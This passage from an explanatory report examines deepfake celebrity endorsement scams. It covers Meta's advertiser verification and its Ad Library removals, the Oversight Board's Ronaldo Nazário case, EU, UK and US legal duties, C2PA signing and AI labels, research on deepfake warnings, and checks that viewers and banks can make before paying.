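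In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam adverts in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29 per cent. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reports much larger reductions over about a year, of 96 per cent in investment scam adverts and 94 per cent in adverts that impersonate somebody, and attributes them to stricter regulation. Of the published figures, the one for impersonation comes closest to measuring fake endorsements.

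The figures may differ partly because Meta measured the immediate effect of one change, while the ministry's figures cover a longer period in which Taiwan also began scanning adverts with its own AI system and opened a public reporting portal. The counting method may also matter, but Reuters does not report how the ministry counted the adverts. The 29 per cent is therefore the better estimate of the effect of verification alone, and the ministry's figures suggest how much a government might achieve by combining verification with other measures and heavy fines.

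Verified advertisers also break the rules. Meta found in one analysis that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details. If this refers to total volume, a third of the problematic advertising came from advertisers who had submitted their details.

Meta's experiments also showed that its system sent many of the blocked adverts to people in other countries. A fraudster often selects several countries at once, so when an advert is blocked in Taiwan, the same budget buys more views elsewhere. Staff concluded that verification would only move the harm unless Meta enforced it worldwide. Meta blocked Horwitz from advertising in Taiwan or Singapore without verification, so he chose the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil instead.

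Japanese regulators were worried about investment scams and AI-made celebrity endorsements, and Meta feared that they too would demand advertiser verification. Its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people were searching for in the Ad Library, Meta's public database of adverts. They repeated those searches and deleted the scams they found, until they went days without finding any. Japan did not make verification compulsory.

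Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. The removals protected people, but they also made the library a poor measure of the problem, because Meta had removed adverts most thoroughly where regulators were looking. A researcher who searches the library for a celebrity's name may find few fakes while others continue to run under different wording.

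### The Ronaldo Nazário case

In September 2024, a Facebook user posted a fake video endorsement and paid to promote it. In the video, the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to say that people could earn more from Plinko, an online game, than from working as a teacher or bus driver. *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about what to remove, describes how the post went through most of Meta's defences in turn.

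The post had more than 600,000 views, and over 50 people reported it. Meta left the video up and one of them appealed, but Meta did not prioritize either the report or the appeal for human review. At some point Meta disabled the paid promotion for breaking its advertising rules. This did not trigger a check of the post, so the video stayed up as an ordinary post until the Board selected the case.

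The Board overturned Meta's decision on 22 May 2025. It found that Meta's ordinary reviewers were not allowed to remove a post for impersonating a celebrity to defraud people. Only specialist teams could, because Meta wanted to make sure that the celebrity had not really endorsed the product. The Board concluded that Meta was probably leaving up a great deal of fraud to protect a small number of genuine endorsements, although celebrities often have contacts at Meta who can correct a mistake. The 95 per cent threshold involves the same trade-off.

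The Board recommended giving ordinary reviewers a list of signs to look for, such as watermarks or a voice that does not match the lips. This would have worked here, because Ronaldo's lips were visibly out of time, but it will work less often as lip-sync software improves. Better software would not have hidden the post's misleading link, which promised Plinko but opened a different game, Bubble Shooter. A reviewer could have removed the post for that alone, because the mismatch broke Meta's spam rules whether or not Ronaldo had agreed to appear.

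The recommendation, unlike the decision on the post, was not binding. In *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025), updated that August, Meta said it was still "assessing the feasibility" of changes, including face-matching tools for its reviewers.

### Which legal duties are in force

Meta's documents suggest that legal pressure changes what platforms do. One from November 2024 records a decision to vet advertisers more strictly only in response to impending regulation, though Stone denied that this was company policy. The rules and cases that could supply such pressure are at very different stages:

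| Rule or case | What a platform faces | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan's verification rules | A fine for each unverified scam advert | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | In force, but the finding against Meta is preliminary |
| EU Payment Services Regulation | Repaying banks for some refunds | Pending, with a final vote due on 14 December |
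| UK Online Safety Act's advertising duties | A fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue | Passed in 2023, but not in force at the end of 2025 |
| Rhode Island's suit against Meta | Penalties, repayments and a court order | Allegations only |

### The European Commission's case

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done neither properly for scam adverts. Its first example of an insufficiently assessed tactic was AI-made or altered content that falsely shows public figures as having profited from an investment. It said the risk had stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments, and that Meta had no adequate measures to detect fake accounts posting scam adverts in bulk.

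The Commission suggested remedies including advertiser verification, better training for reviewers and sharing warnings with banks, none of which requires Meta to decide whether a video is a deepfake.

ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. Meta said that it already uses advertiser verification and had removed 159 million scam adverts in the past year. That is a lot of removals, but nobody can work out what share Meta caught without knowing how many scam adverts ran. The figure also can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, which is the number of times people saw scam adverts, not the number of adverts.

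Meta can now examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The maximum fine would be more than $12 billion, because Meta's 2025 revenue exceeded $200 billion. So far the Commission has fined only two platforms under the Act, X for €120 million and the shopping site Temu for €200 million, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*. A fine of either size would be under a twentieth of Meta's yearly earnings from high-risk scam adverts, according to its own documents. The Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024, so the preliminary stage alone took more than two and a half years.

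### Lawsuits in the United States

Rhode Island sued Meta on 22 October 2026 under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The state alleges that Meta let scam adverts continue because they were profitable, while telling the public it was working to stop them (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). It wants Meta to pay a penalty for every breach, compensate consumers and give up what it earned from the adverts. It also wants the court to appoint a monitor (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

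Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said the attorney general had refused to discuss its protections (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). No court has ruled on the claims. The complaint draws on the Reuters documents, so it should not count as independent confirmation of them.

The state also alleges that Meta helped to design and target the adverts. Section 230, an American law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for material that other people supply, but a platform that helps to create an advert has a weaker claim to that protection. Horwitz's test provides some support for the allegation, because Meta's software offered him ten AI-generated versions of his advert. He declined all ten, including one that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system".

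Several other plaintiffs have made similar claims:

- Two investment professionals sued in October 2025 because scam adverts used their names and images, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Accused in Lawsuit of Profiting From Scam Impersonation Ads* (2025).
- The Virgin Islands Department of Licensing and Consumer Affairs (2025) sued that December, accusing Meta of knowingly exposing users to fraud.
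- Santa Clara County in California sued in May 2026, as its law firm announced in BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution* (2026).
- Three people who lost money to cryptocurrency scams sued in September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026).

The investment professionals' position is closest to a celebrity's, because they are suing over the use of their own faces and reputations. The victims' case could matter more to people like Karen, because a fine paid to a government does not return their savings.

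### Who should repay the victim

The EU's Payment Services Regulation would move some of the cost of fraud onto companies. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. A committee of the European Parliament backed it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December.

Subject to conditions, the regulation would make banks refund customers within 15 business days if they were tricked by someone posing as their bank, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most victims of fake endorsements would probably not qualify, because the fraudsters pose as a celebrity and then as a broker.

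Under the deal that negotiators announced in November 2025, a platform would have to repay a bank that had refunded a customer if someone had reported the fraudulent content to the platform and it had failed to remove it. The platform would not be liable for a fake that nobody reported or a loss that the bank did not have to refund. Another part of the deal may help more with fake endorsements. It would require anyone advertising financial services on a very large platform to show that they are authorised to offer them. This would block ads for an unlicensed trading scheme without anyone having to review the video, unless the fraudster used a licensed firm's identity.

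A UK regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54 per cent of all payment scam losses in 2023. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 will require the largest platforms to use proportionate systems to prevent people from encountering fraudulent adverts, and to remove such adverts quickly once they know about them. Before the duty can take effect, Ofcom, the communications regulator, must register the platforms it covers and issue a code of practice, and it had done neither by the end of 2025.

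In one internal analysis, Meta estimated that possible European and British rules making it responsible for its users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. It expected to spend $2 billion on verifying every advertiser and feared losing $7.9 billion in revenue by blocking unverified ones, a combined $9.9 billion that is slightly more than the liability estimate.

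## AI labels and signed video

Three measures are meant to provide reliable information about how a video was made, so that nobody has to search it for faults. A visible label is a notice, such as "AI-made", that viewers can read. A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator adds to the picture or sound for software to detect. Provenance data is signed information attached to a file about who or what made it and what they changed.

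| Measure | Who adds it | How people read it | How a fraudster avoids it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible label | The maker or the platform | By looking | Leaves it off |
| Hidden watermark | The generator | With detection software | Uses a generator that adds none |
| Provenance data | A camera, editing program or publisher | With software that checks the signature | Removes it or never adds it |

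### Labels and watermarks

A watermark should be harder to remove than a label, which a fraudster can crop out. AI Productivity's *AI Content Labeling Systems Face Their Biggest Test Yet* describes SynthID, Google's watermark, which changes video frames or audio waveforms too slightly for people to notice and is supposed to survive cropping and compression.

Checking a video for one company's watermark cannot rule out that another company's generator made it. According to the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, TikTok's detection tool looks for both watermarks and provenance data, but the company warns that it may miss even AI videos made on TikTok if the watermark has degraded or someone has removed the data.

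Fraudsters can also choose a generator that adds no watermark. Some generators are free to download, including three of the seven in the DF26 test. If a developer adds the watermark in a separate step after generation, anyone who runs the program on their own computer can delete that step. A watermark built into the model is harder to remove.

### How C2PA's signed records work

The main standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press. C2PA calls its signed records Content Credentials. A broadcaster could, for example, attach them to an interview with Martin Lewis.

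The camera calculates a hash, a number that serves as the file's fingerprint. C2PA uses a method called SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different number. The camera stores the hash in a record called a manifest, along with details such as the camera model.

The camera then signs the manifest with a secret key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate links the public key to a named signer. According to C2PA, a certification authority confirms the signer's identity before issuing the certificate, and the signer cannot change the name afterwards.

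When an editor exports a shorter version of a signed interview, the editing program adds a new signed manifest and keeps the earlier one. C2PA recommends adding manifests only at significant events, such as creation or export, because signing takes time and a long chain is harder to check. An editor can remove a detail from the earlier manifest, perhaps to protect a source, but the new manifest records the removal.

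When someone opens a signed video, their software finds the latest manifest and checks its signature, the time of signing and whether anyone has revoked the certificate. It then checks the recorded details, the earlier files used in the video and finally the video itself, following the order in C2PA's *Content Credentials*. If somebody has changed the video without adding a new manifest, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. The software also looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. A separate list covers the services that certify the time of signing, so a signature can remain valid after the certificate expires (C2PA, 2025).

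Software can show the result as a small "CR" icon that opens the video's history, so viewers do not have to follow the process behind it.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with the signer's key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the recorded details are true, that the person on screen agreed to appear or that the offer is honest.

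A video's signature often identifies a product rather than a person. C2PA issues its certificates for cameras and programs that pass an evaluation, so a signature may show only which program exported the video. A fraudster could assemble a fake endorsement in such a program and export it with a valid signature, or play a deepfake on a good screen and film it with a signing camera. In the second case, the signature would correctly show that the camera had filmed the video, but the video would still appear to show Lewis.

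AI generators such as OpenAI's Sora have also attached Content Credentials to their videos. A valid signature on one of these videos is evidence that it is synthetic, so a viewer who treats every "CR" icon as a mark of authenticity would misread the label.

The most useful signature on a celebrity advert would be the celebrity's own, applied to the finished version. But it would cover only the video, so a fraudster could copy a genuine signed advert unchanged and attach a link to a different website.

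### How many platforms display the information

Provenance data is easy to lose. Social media platforms usually compress videos when people upload them, so the file no longer matches its fingerprint. Platforms can check the signature before compressing the video and then sign a new record, but many delete the data instead. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore points out that a screen recording also omits the data.

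In 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora and uploaded it, with its Content Credentials, to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, and it made the notice hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*.

In a larger audit that October, the online publication Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool.

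Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only one of the five platforms that had not improved since October.

Some of the failures occurred because companies used different formats. Meta's AI tool marked its images with an older kind of metadata, which Instagram recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to the IPTC, the standards body for news metadata. Other failures came from ordinary handling of the files. In an earlier test, Indicator found that saving an AI video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata.

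Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped to develop the standard, told Indicator that some platforms use the data only internally. This could still help against fraud if a platform used it to review adverts.

Platforms would probably label fraudsters' videos less often than Indicator's test posts. Indicator used mainstream tools that mostly mark their output, and it wanted the platforms to find the marks. It also tested ordinary posts, not paid adverts.

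### What a missing signature means

A viewer who sees no signature on a celebrity video might conclude that it is fake. Whether this is reasonable depends on how many genuine videos are signed.

Suppose a share *s* of genuine videos is signed and no fakes are. If *s* is 5 per cent, 950 of every 1,000 genuine videos lack a signature, and so does every fake. A missing signature is then only 1,000/950, or about 1.05, times as common among fakes as among genuine videos. If *s* is 95 per cent, 50 of every 1,000 genuine videos lack a signature, so a missing signature is 20 times as common among fakes. In general, a missing signature multiplies the odds that a video is fake by 1/(1 − *s*).

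| Share of genuine videos signed | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a fake, if 10% before | Chance of a fake, if 50% before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.05 | 10.5% | 51.3% |
| 50% | 2 | 18.2% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 20 | 69.0% | 95.2% |

Signing therefore helps viewers little until most publishers do it, so the first publishers have little reason to start. Raising *s* from 5 to 50 per cent less than doubles the multiplier, while raising it from 50 to 95 per cent increases the multiplier tenfold.

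Platforms also have to show the signature to viewers. If publishers sign 95 per cent of genuine videos but the platform displays only a third of the signatures, viewers see one on about 32 per cent of genuine videos. A missing signature then multiplies the odds that a video is fake by about 1.5 instead of 20. TikTok labelled AI content roughly a third of the time in Indicator's second audit, although neither audit tested signatures on genuine footage.

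If a share *f* of fakes also has signatures that viewers would accept, the multiplier becomes (1 − *f*)/(1 − *s*). With *s* at 95 per cent and *f* at 20 per cent, the multiplier is 16. A missing signature would still be strong evidence of a fake, but a signature would no longer prove that a video was genuine.

One celebrity can raise *s* without waiting for everyone else. If Lewis signed every video he appeared in, and viewers knew this and could see the signatures, an unsigned one would be very suspicious. A platform could also refuse any advert that shows his face unless he has signed the finished version, so viewers wouldn't have to notice a missing icon. Face matching would find the adverts, and the signature would show whether he had agreed to appear. None of the three large platforms' likeness systems is known to work this way.

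### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has imposed marking and labelling duties on two groups since 2 August 2026.

Companies that develop AI systems and offer them in the EU, known as providers, must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and must provide a way to detect it. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with this duty. The marks must withstand ordinary changes and deliberate attacks as far as is technically feasible.

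Deployers are the people and organisations that use AI systems for anything other than purely personal purposes. They must clearly disclose that a deepfake is AI-generated or altered, no later than when somebody first sees it. The provider's hidden mark does not satisfy this duty, because viewers can't see it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of a company outside the EU that counts as a deployer because it makes a celebrity deepfake for an advert shown in the EU. The personal exemption would not protect a lone fraudster, because the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* treats any activity that regularly earns money as professional.

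Fraudsters are legally required to label their deepfakes. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The fine seems unlikely to deter someone who already risks prison for fraud, and the authorities would have to find the fraudster before they could impose it.

The duty on providers is more promising because it applies to companies that regulators can find. It also covers free and open-source systems, but not components such as a model that someone else must build into a working system. It does not require providers to keep a full edit history. A voluntary code of practice published in June 2026 sets out ways to comply.

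Platforms that only carry other people's videos have no duties under Article 50. The Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve marks and labels, but the stripping that Indicator found would not in itself break this law. China went further in September 2025, when it began requiring platforms to review and label AI content.

Article 50 also does not increase the share of genuine videos that are signed, so it does not solve the missing-signature problem. It may create a similar problem for watermarks, because fraudsters can choose tools that add none. If 90 per cent of fakes had a watermark, finding none in a video would cut the odds that it was fake to a tenth of what they were. But if none of the fraudsters' videos had one, its absence would be no evidence that a celebrity advert is genuine, however common watermarks are elsewhere.

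### Whether people disregard a video they know is fake

A label also has to change what viewers believe. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in three experiments, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). In the first two, participants watched a man introduced as a local official admit to taking a bribe. In the third, a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the control groups, background noise hid the confession.

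The table gives the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Participants | Fake, no warning | Fake, with warning | Confession hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 175 | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 275 | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 223 | 87.5% | 56.0% | Not tested |

The warning helped, but about half of the people who read it still relied on the video. In the first two experiments, the warned groups rated guilt 0.96 and 0.60 standard deviations higher on a seven-point scale than the control groups did. Even among the 52 people in the first experiment who read the warning and agreed that the video was fake, 53.8 per cent used the video to conclude that the man was guilty.

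These results may overstate the problem because the official and the influencer were invented, and participants had almost no other information about them. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story and judged the speaker guilty even though they knew the video was fake.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a politician. A warning that the video was probably false reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned participants still thought him guiltier than people who had seen no video. The warning explained about 13 per cent of the variation in the first experiment and 6 per cent in the second, after allowing for the other factors tested.

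In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning reduced belief more when she was introduced as the doctor. This is mildly encouraging for the use of warnings on fake endorsements, which rely on trusted people. But participants had to look at the warning for at least five seconds, and people may not notice a small label on a social media post.

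Other work suggests people can remember a label well. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues showed 204 people labelled videos of Joe Biden. Participants later correctly recalled 93.8 per cent of the deepfakes and 84.2 per cent of the real videos. However, people may still be influenced by a video they remember was fake. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes research in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake videos of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations.

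Labels can also affect videos that do not have them. Spearing and colleagues cite evidence that labelling some misleading content leads people to trust the rest more, which would help a fraudster whose advert has no label. They also cite studies in which warnings reduced trust in everything. In Clark and Lewandowsky's study, a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered belief in a real confession from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3.

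None of these experiments involved asking people for money. Someone can go on suspecting a politician without losing anything, but a viewer who knows that Lewis never recommended an investment has an obvious reason not to pay for it. The closest evidence is the Ontario regulator's experiment with imaginary money, in which a browser warning about the risk of fraud reduced investment in scams. An "AI-made" label might do less, because an honest company that uses AI with a celebrity's consent would have to display the same label.

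## Checks made outside the video

A viewer who cannot question the person in a video can check with a source that the fraudster does not control. A website or phone number that the viewer finds independently is usually outside the fraudster's control, unlike the link and number in the advert. In a British factsheet, the Deep Truth Project and Friends Against Scams advise people to "judge the request, not how real it looks", advice that will still hold when deepfakes improve.

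The times in this table are rough estimates for somebody with a phone in hand.

| Source | Time | If it supports the offer | If nothing turns up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person's official website or account | 30 seconds | The endorsement is probably real | Weak evidence of a fake, unless the site lists everything |
| The charity's register entry and donation page | 1 minute | The charity exists, and money given on its page should reach it | The charity may be fake, small or exempt |
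| The financial regulator's register | 2 minutes | A firm of that name may sell that service | The firm probably has no right to sell it |
| A number found independently | 5 minutes or more | The organisation confirms the request | An unanswered call shows nothing |

### Asking the person, the charity or the regulator

One Facebook advert led to a fake BBC article claiming that Martin Lewis had been arrested and had endorsed a trading platform called Swiftgate Montark. In *Fake ‘BBC’ article falsely claims that Martin Lewis has been arrested*, the charity Full Fact reports that Lewis had never posted about the platform and that his website did not mention it. The BBC and a spokesperson for Lewis's site both confirmed that the article was fake. Viewers can search Lewis's site themselves in seconds, although they can't easily get a statement from the BBC.

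A clear denial shows that an endorsement is fake, but it may come too late. The absence of a denial is weakest as evidence that an endorsement is real when the advert is new. Suppose a celebrity's staff never deny a real endorsement and eventually deny 80 per cent of fakes, but only 10 per cent on the first day. A viewer who starts at a 50 per cent chance of a fake and finds no denial on the first day should still put the chance at 47 per cent. If there is still no denial after the staff have issued all the denials they will make, the chance falls to 17 per cent.

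A verification tick or a convincing profile can also mislead. The fake "Tesla" channel on YouTube had a tick, and *Martin Lewis scam adverts* (Sproson) shows convincing fake Lewis accounts on X. Checking a second official channel helps, because a thief who has taken over a social media account may not control the person's website. A general search can help too. *Beware these AI-generated scam ads falsely featuring Martin Lewis* (Sproson, 2026) reports that when a fake story about Lewis on *Question Time* spread in May 2026, a search for his name and the programme found no sign that he had appeared recently. It is safer to skip the sponsored results, since the ASA also takes reports of scams in paid search adverts.

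For a donation appeal, the British campaign *Donate with confidence* recommends looking up the charity's name and number on the public register, which also shows its purpose and how it spends its money. A fraudster can copy a real name and number, so an entry does not prove that the charity made the video. A genuine charity may also be missing from the register, because most charities in England and Wales have to register only if their income is at least £5,000 a year, and some are exempt.

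Choosing the right payment page therefore matters more than checking the register. Giving through a charity's own website is one of the most reliable ways to make sure it gets the money, according to the Fundraising Regulator's *Safer giving advice*. The donor has to reach that site without using the video's link. The regulator also suggests looking for a padlock in the browser, but the padlock shows only that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudster's site can have one too.

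Almost all financial firms in the UK need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), so a firm missing from its register is a strong warning. A listing is weaker evidence that an offer is genuine. The FCA's *Clone firms and individuals* (2016) describes fraudsters who copy a real firm's name, address and reference number, and may even send people to the real firm's website while giving them a different phone number. Someone who searches only for the name will find the real firm's entry, which doesn't show whether they are dealing with that firm.

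The FCA recommends checking that the firm has permission for the particular product, then comparing its listed contact details with the ones the caller gave. Fraudsters sometimes claim that the listed details are out of date, which is unlikely because the FCA updates them about once a day. Critics quoted in Financial Reporter's *FCA launches new Firm Checker tool to tackle financial fraud* say that fraudsters use registered firms as decoys, then move victims to another company. An investor should repeat the check if the company name changes, as it often did in the leaked call-centre cases.

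The FCA also publishes a *Warning List of unauthorised firms*. A firm's appearance on it is reason enough to stop, but a firm missing from the list may still be unauthorised, because such firms often change their names before the regulator hears of them. The list had 17,625 entries in an archived copy from March 2026 and has since grown to 19,101.

A phone call is the slowest check, but it lets the viewer ask questions, which a recorded video does not. Anybody can ring the charity or firm that the celebrity seems to recommend and ask whether the payment details are genuine. In the UK, dialling 159 connects customers to their bank. The Deep Truth Project and Friends Against Scams advise waiting a few minutes after a suspicious call before dialling, or using another phone, because criminals can sometimes keep the line open and answer the next call.

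### Martin Lewis's refusal to advertise

Lewis has made most of these checks unnecessary for adverts that show his face. In a September 2017 YouTube video he said, "I never do Facebook adverts" (Hastings, 2017, *Liars using money saving expert to con victims*). His March 2018 warning, quoted by the accountancy body CIPFA, was broader: "I don't do adverts." Full Fact notes that his social media profile picture has carried the words "I don't do ads". According to Sproson's guide, updated in March 2026, neither Lewis nor his website ever endorses products.

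This refusal works because Lewis made it before the fraudsters made their videos. It also works however real a video looks. Lewis never endorses anything, so viewers can reject every endorsement that appears to come from him without rejecting a genuine one.

The rule has a small exception for MoneySavingExpert's own promotions. Sproson's guide calls an advert fake if it shows Lewis and does not link back to the site. The rule also identifies false endorsements rather than false companies, since some of the energy firms in the guide may be real businesses that used his face without permission.

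Viewers have to know the rule and remember it in time. One reader, Richard, tried to deposit £200 after seeing a fake Martin Lewis advert, and didn't remember that Lewis does not endorse such schemes until the payment was declined. Another reader's 85-year-old mother was filling in her details and would not accept that the advert was a scam, because "Martin Lewis says it's a good money-earner". According to Ramsey in *Scam alert*, a NatWest customer lost £150,000 to a scam that impersonated Lewis.

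Lewis's short statement, "I don't do ads", also doesn't help people who don't realise they are looking at an advert. Karen thought the fake Lewis was on the news. His longer statement, that he never endorses products, would have applied to her case. Fraudsters have kept impersonating him despite his refusal to endorse products.

### What others can publish instead

Celebrities and charities can publicly rule out specific kinds of endorsement or appeal, although they can't say that every advert or request for money is fake. A footballer may have a real boot contract, and a charity needs donations. The ASA points out that celebrities who endorse products don't usually promote complex investments or miracle cures, so a singer who sells perfume could publish a permanent statement that she will never recommend an investment or a medicine.

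A celebrity could publish a complete, dated list of current endorsements on their own website, with a link to each company. Any advert missing from the list would then be suspect. MoneySavingExpert already does something similar by telling readers that the main sign of a fraud is that they cannot find the deal on its main site. The list would have to stay complete, because if genuine campaigns often appeared a week before the celebrity updated it, fans would learn to ignore a missing entry.

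A charity could use one fixed donation address and repeat it in every film, letter and receipt. Fraudsters could show the real address in a fake video, but they would have to send donors elsewhere to get the money, so donors would be safer typing the address themselves. The charity would have to give up other payment pages or list them all at that address. A pastor could similarly promise never to ask for money in a private message. Both measures cost little compared with C2PA signatures and do not depend on platforms to display them.

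### Warnings and name checks at the bank

If the viewer checks nothing, the bank has the last chance to interrupt the fraud. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) provides the best evidence on warnings. In its online experiment, 8,958 British adults used a mock banking app to consider three payments, one of which was fraudulent. Of those given an ordinary version of the app, 22 per cent made the fraudulent payment, compared with 4 per cent of those given the most successful version, which showed warnings mainly for suspicious payments and added prominent buttons to cancel or postpone.

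The buttons were responsible for most of the improvement. Targeted warnings without them did not significantly reduce fraud. Messages about the money people could lose reduced it by only 18 per cent, and had no significant effect when the fraudulent request came third, perhaps because participants had stopped paying attention. The best version also reduced honest payments from 57 to 50 per cent. Akesson and colleagues think this drop was larger than it would be outside the experiment, because participants knew that some requests might be fraudulent.

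The fraudulent requests concerned a kitchen bill, a laptop and a tax demand, and none involved a friendly adviser on the phone. Karen had such an adviser and sent her money despite Halifax's warning. A cancel button may be much less effective for a customer who has spent weeks talking to the fraudster.

Banks also compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that these checks cover more than 99 per cent of Faster Payments, the country's main system for instant transfers. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar service since October 2025. It returns a match, a close match, no match or "verification not possible", according to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025).

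A mismatch is a reason to stop and ask, but it is too common to prove fraud. In Luxembourg, 14 per cent of checks found no match and 19 per cent found only a close match, according to ABBL's *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*. In a Latvian survey, 68 per cent of people had noticed the checks, and half of those said the service had helped prevent incorrect transfers (Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*). Those transfers include ones caused by simple typing mistakes.

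Name checks work best when a fraudster names a payee the customer knows but gives a different account number. They could therefore expose a fake appeal that uses a real charity's name. They do little against fake investments, because the "adviser" can tell the victim the true name on the account. Karen, for example, transferred £2,000 to an account in her own name, which would have matched.

### Delays and refunds

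Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been allowed to delay a payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, under rules explained in the FCA's *FG24/6*. The delay can last up to 72 hours, and the bank must tell the customer the reason, according to Finextra's *UK payments could be delayed up to three days to prevent fraud*. That may be long enough for a relative to step in or a celebrity to issue a denial, but it also gives the fraudster time to explain the delay away. There seems to be no published figure for how much money these delays save.

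Bank branch staff are trained to recognise possible fraud victims and call the police. UK Finance credits this scheme with preventing £58.8 million in losses in 2025, after 12,034 emergency calls, or about £4,900 a call. The total covers every kind of fraud, including a case in which roofers were waiting outside the bank for a couple. Branch staff cannot help someone who pays through an app at home.

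Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to refund many victims who were tricked into approving a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so both have a reason to stop the payment. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned from Frontier Economics, found that the monthly value of these scams in the first year was about 21 per cent lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. The share of losses refunded rose from 54 to 65 per cent.

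The rules applied to every bank at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Its best evidence that the rules reduced fraud is that the largest falls were at the firms where fraud had been worst, which had the most to lose from paying refunds. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* reports that losses to such scams rose by 19 per cent in 2025, but that figure counts cases by when banks closed them, so it includes older frauds. Refunds reached a record £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). The early fall in fraud may not have lasted, although late claims could also explain the record refunds.

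The rules generally exclude two common steps in fake-endorsement frauds, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and transfers between a victim's own accounts. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew from roughly £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, though Frontier Economics thinks this partly reflects wider growth in cryptocurrency.

The other gap is the 13-month deadline for victims to report the fraud. A company that represents victims found that investment fraud took an average of 18 months to report in 594 of its cases, though its clients may be slower than most victims. Because of these delays, Frontier Economics could not tell whether the rules had reduced investment scams.

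### A one-minute check of a disaster appeal

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, warns that fraudsters may exploit people's generosity after a humanitarian crisis. Donors may never find out that an appeal was fake, so they need to check it before they pay.

Suppose that, the day after a flood, a famous singer appears in a video asking for money for the "Riverside Flood Fund", an invented charity. A clock counts down beside a donation link. A viewer in England could spend the next minute like this:

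1. **0–10 seconds:** Leave the link alone and note the charity's name. If the video asks for payment through a money-transfer company, stop. The Fundraising Regulator describes such requests as a popular scam.
2. **10–30 seconds:** Find the official charity register through a search engine, skip the sponsored results and enter the name.
3. **30–50 seconds:** Open the charity's website from its register entry and look for the flood appeal.
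4. **50–60 seconds:** Donate on that site, or close the page and decide later.

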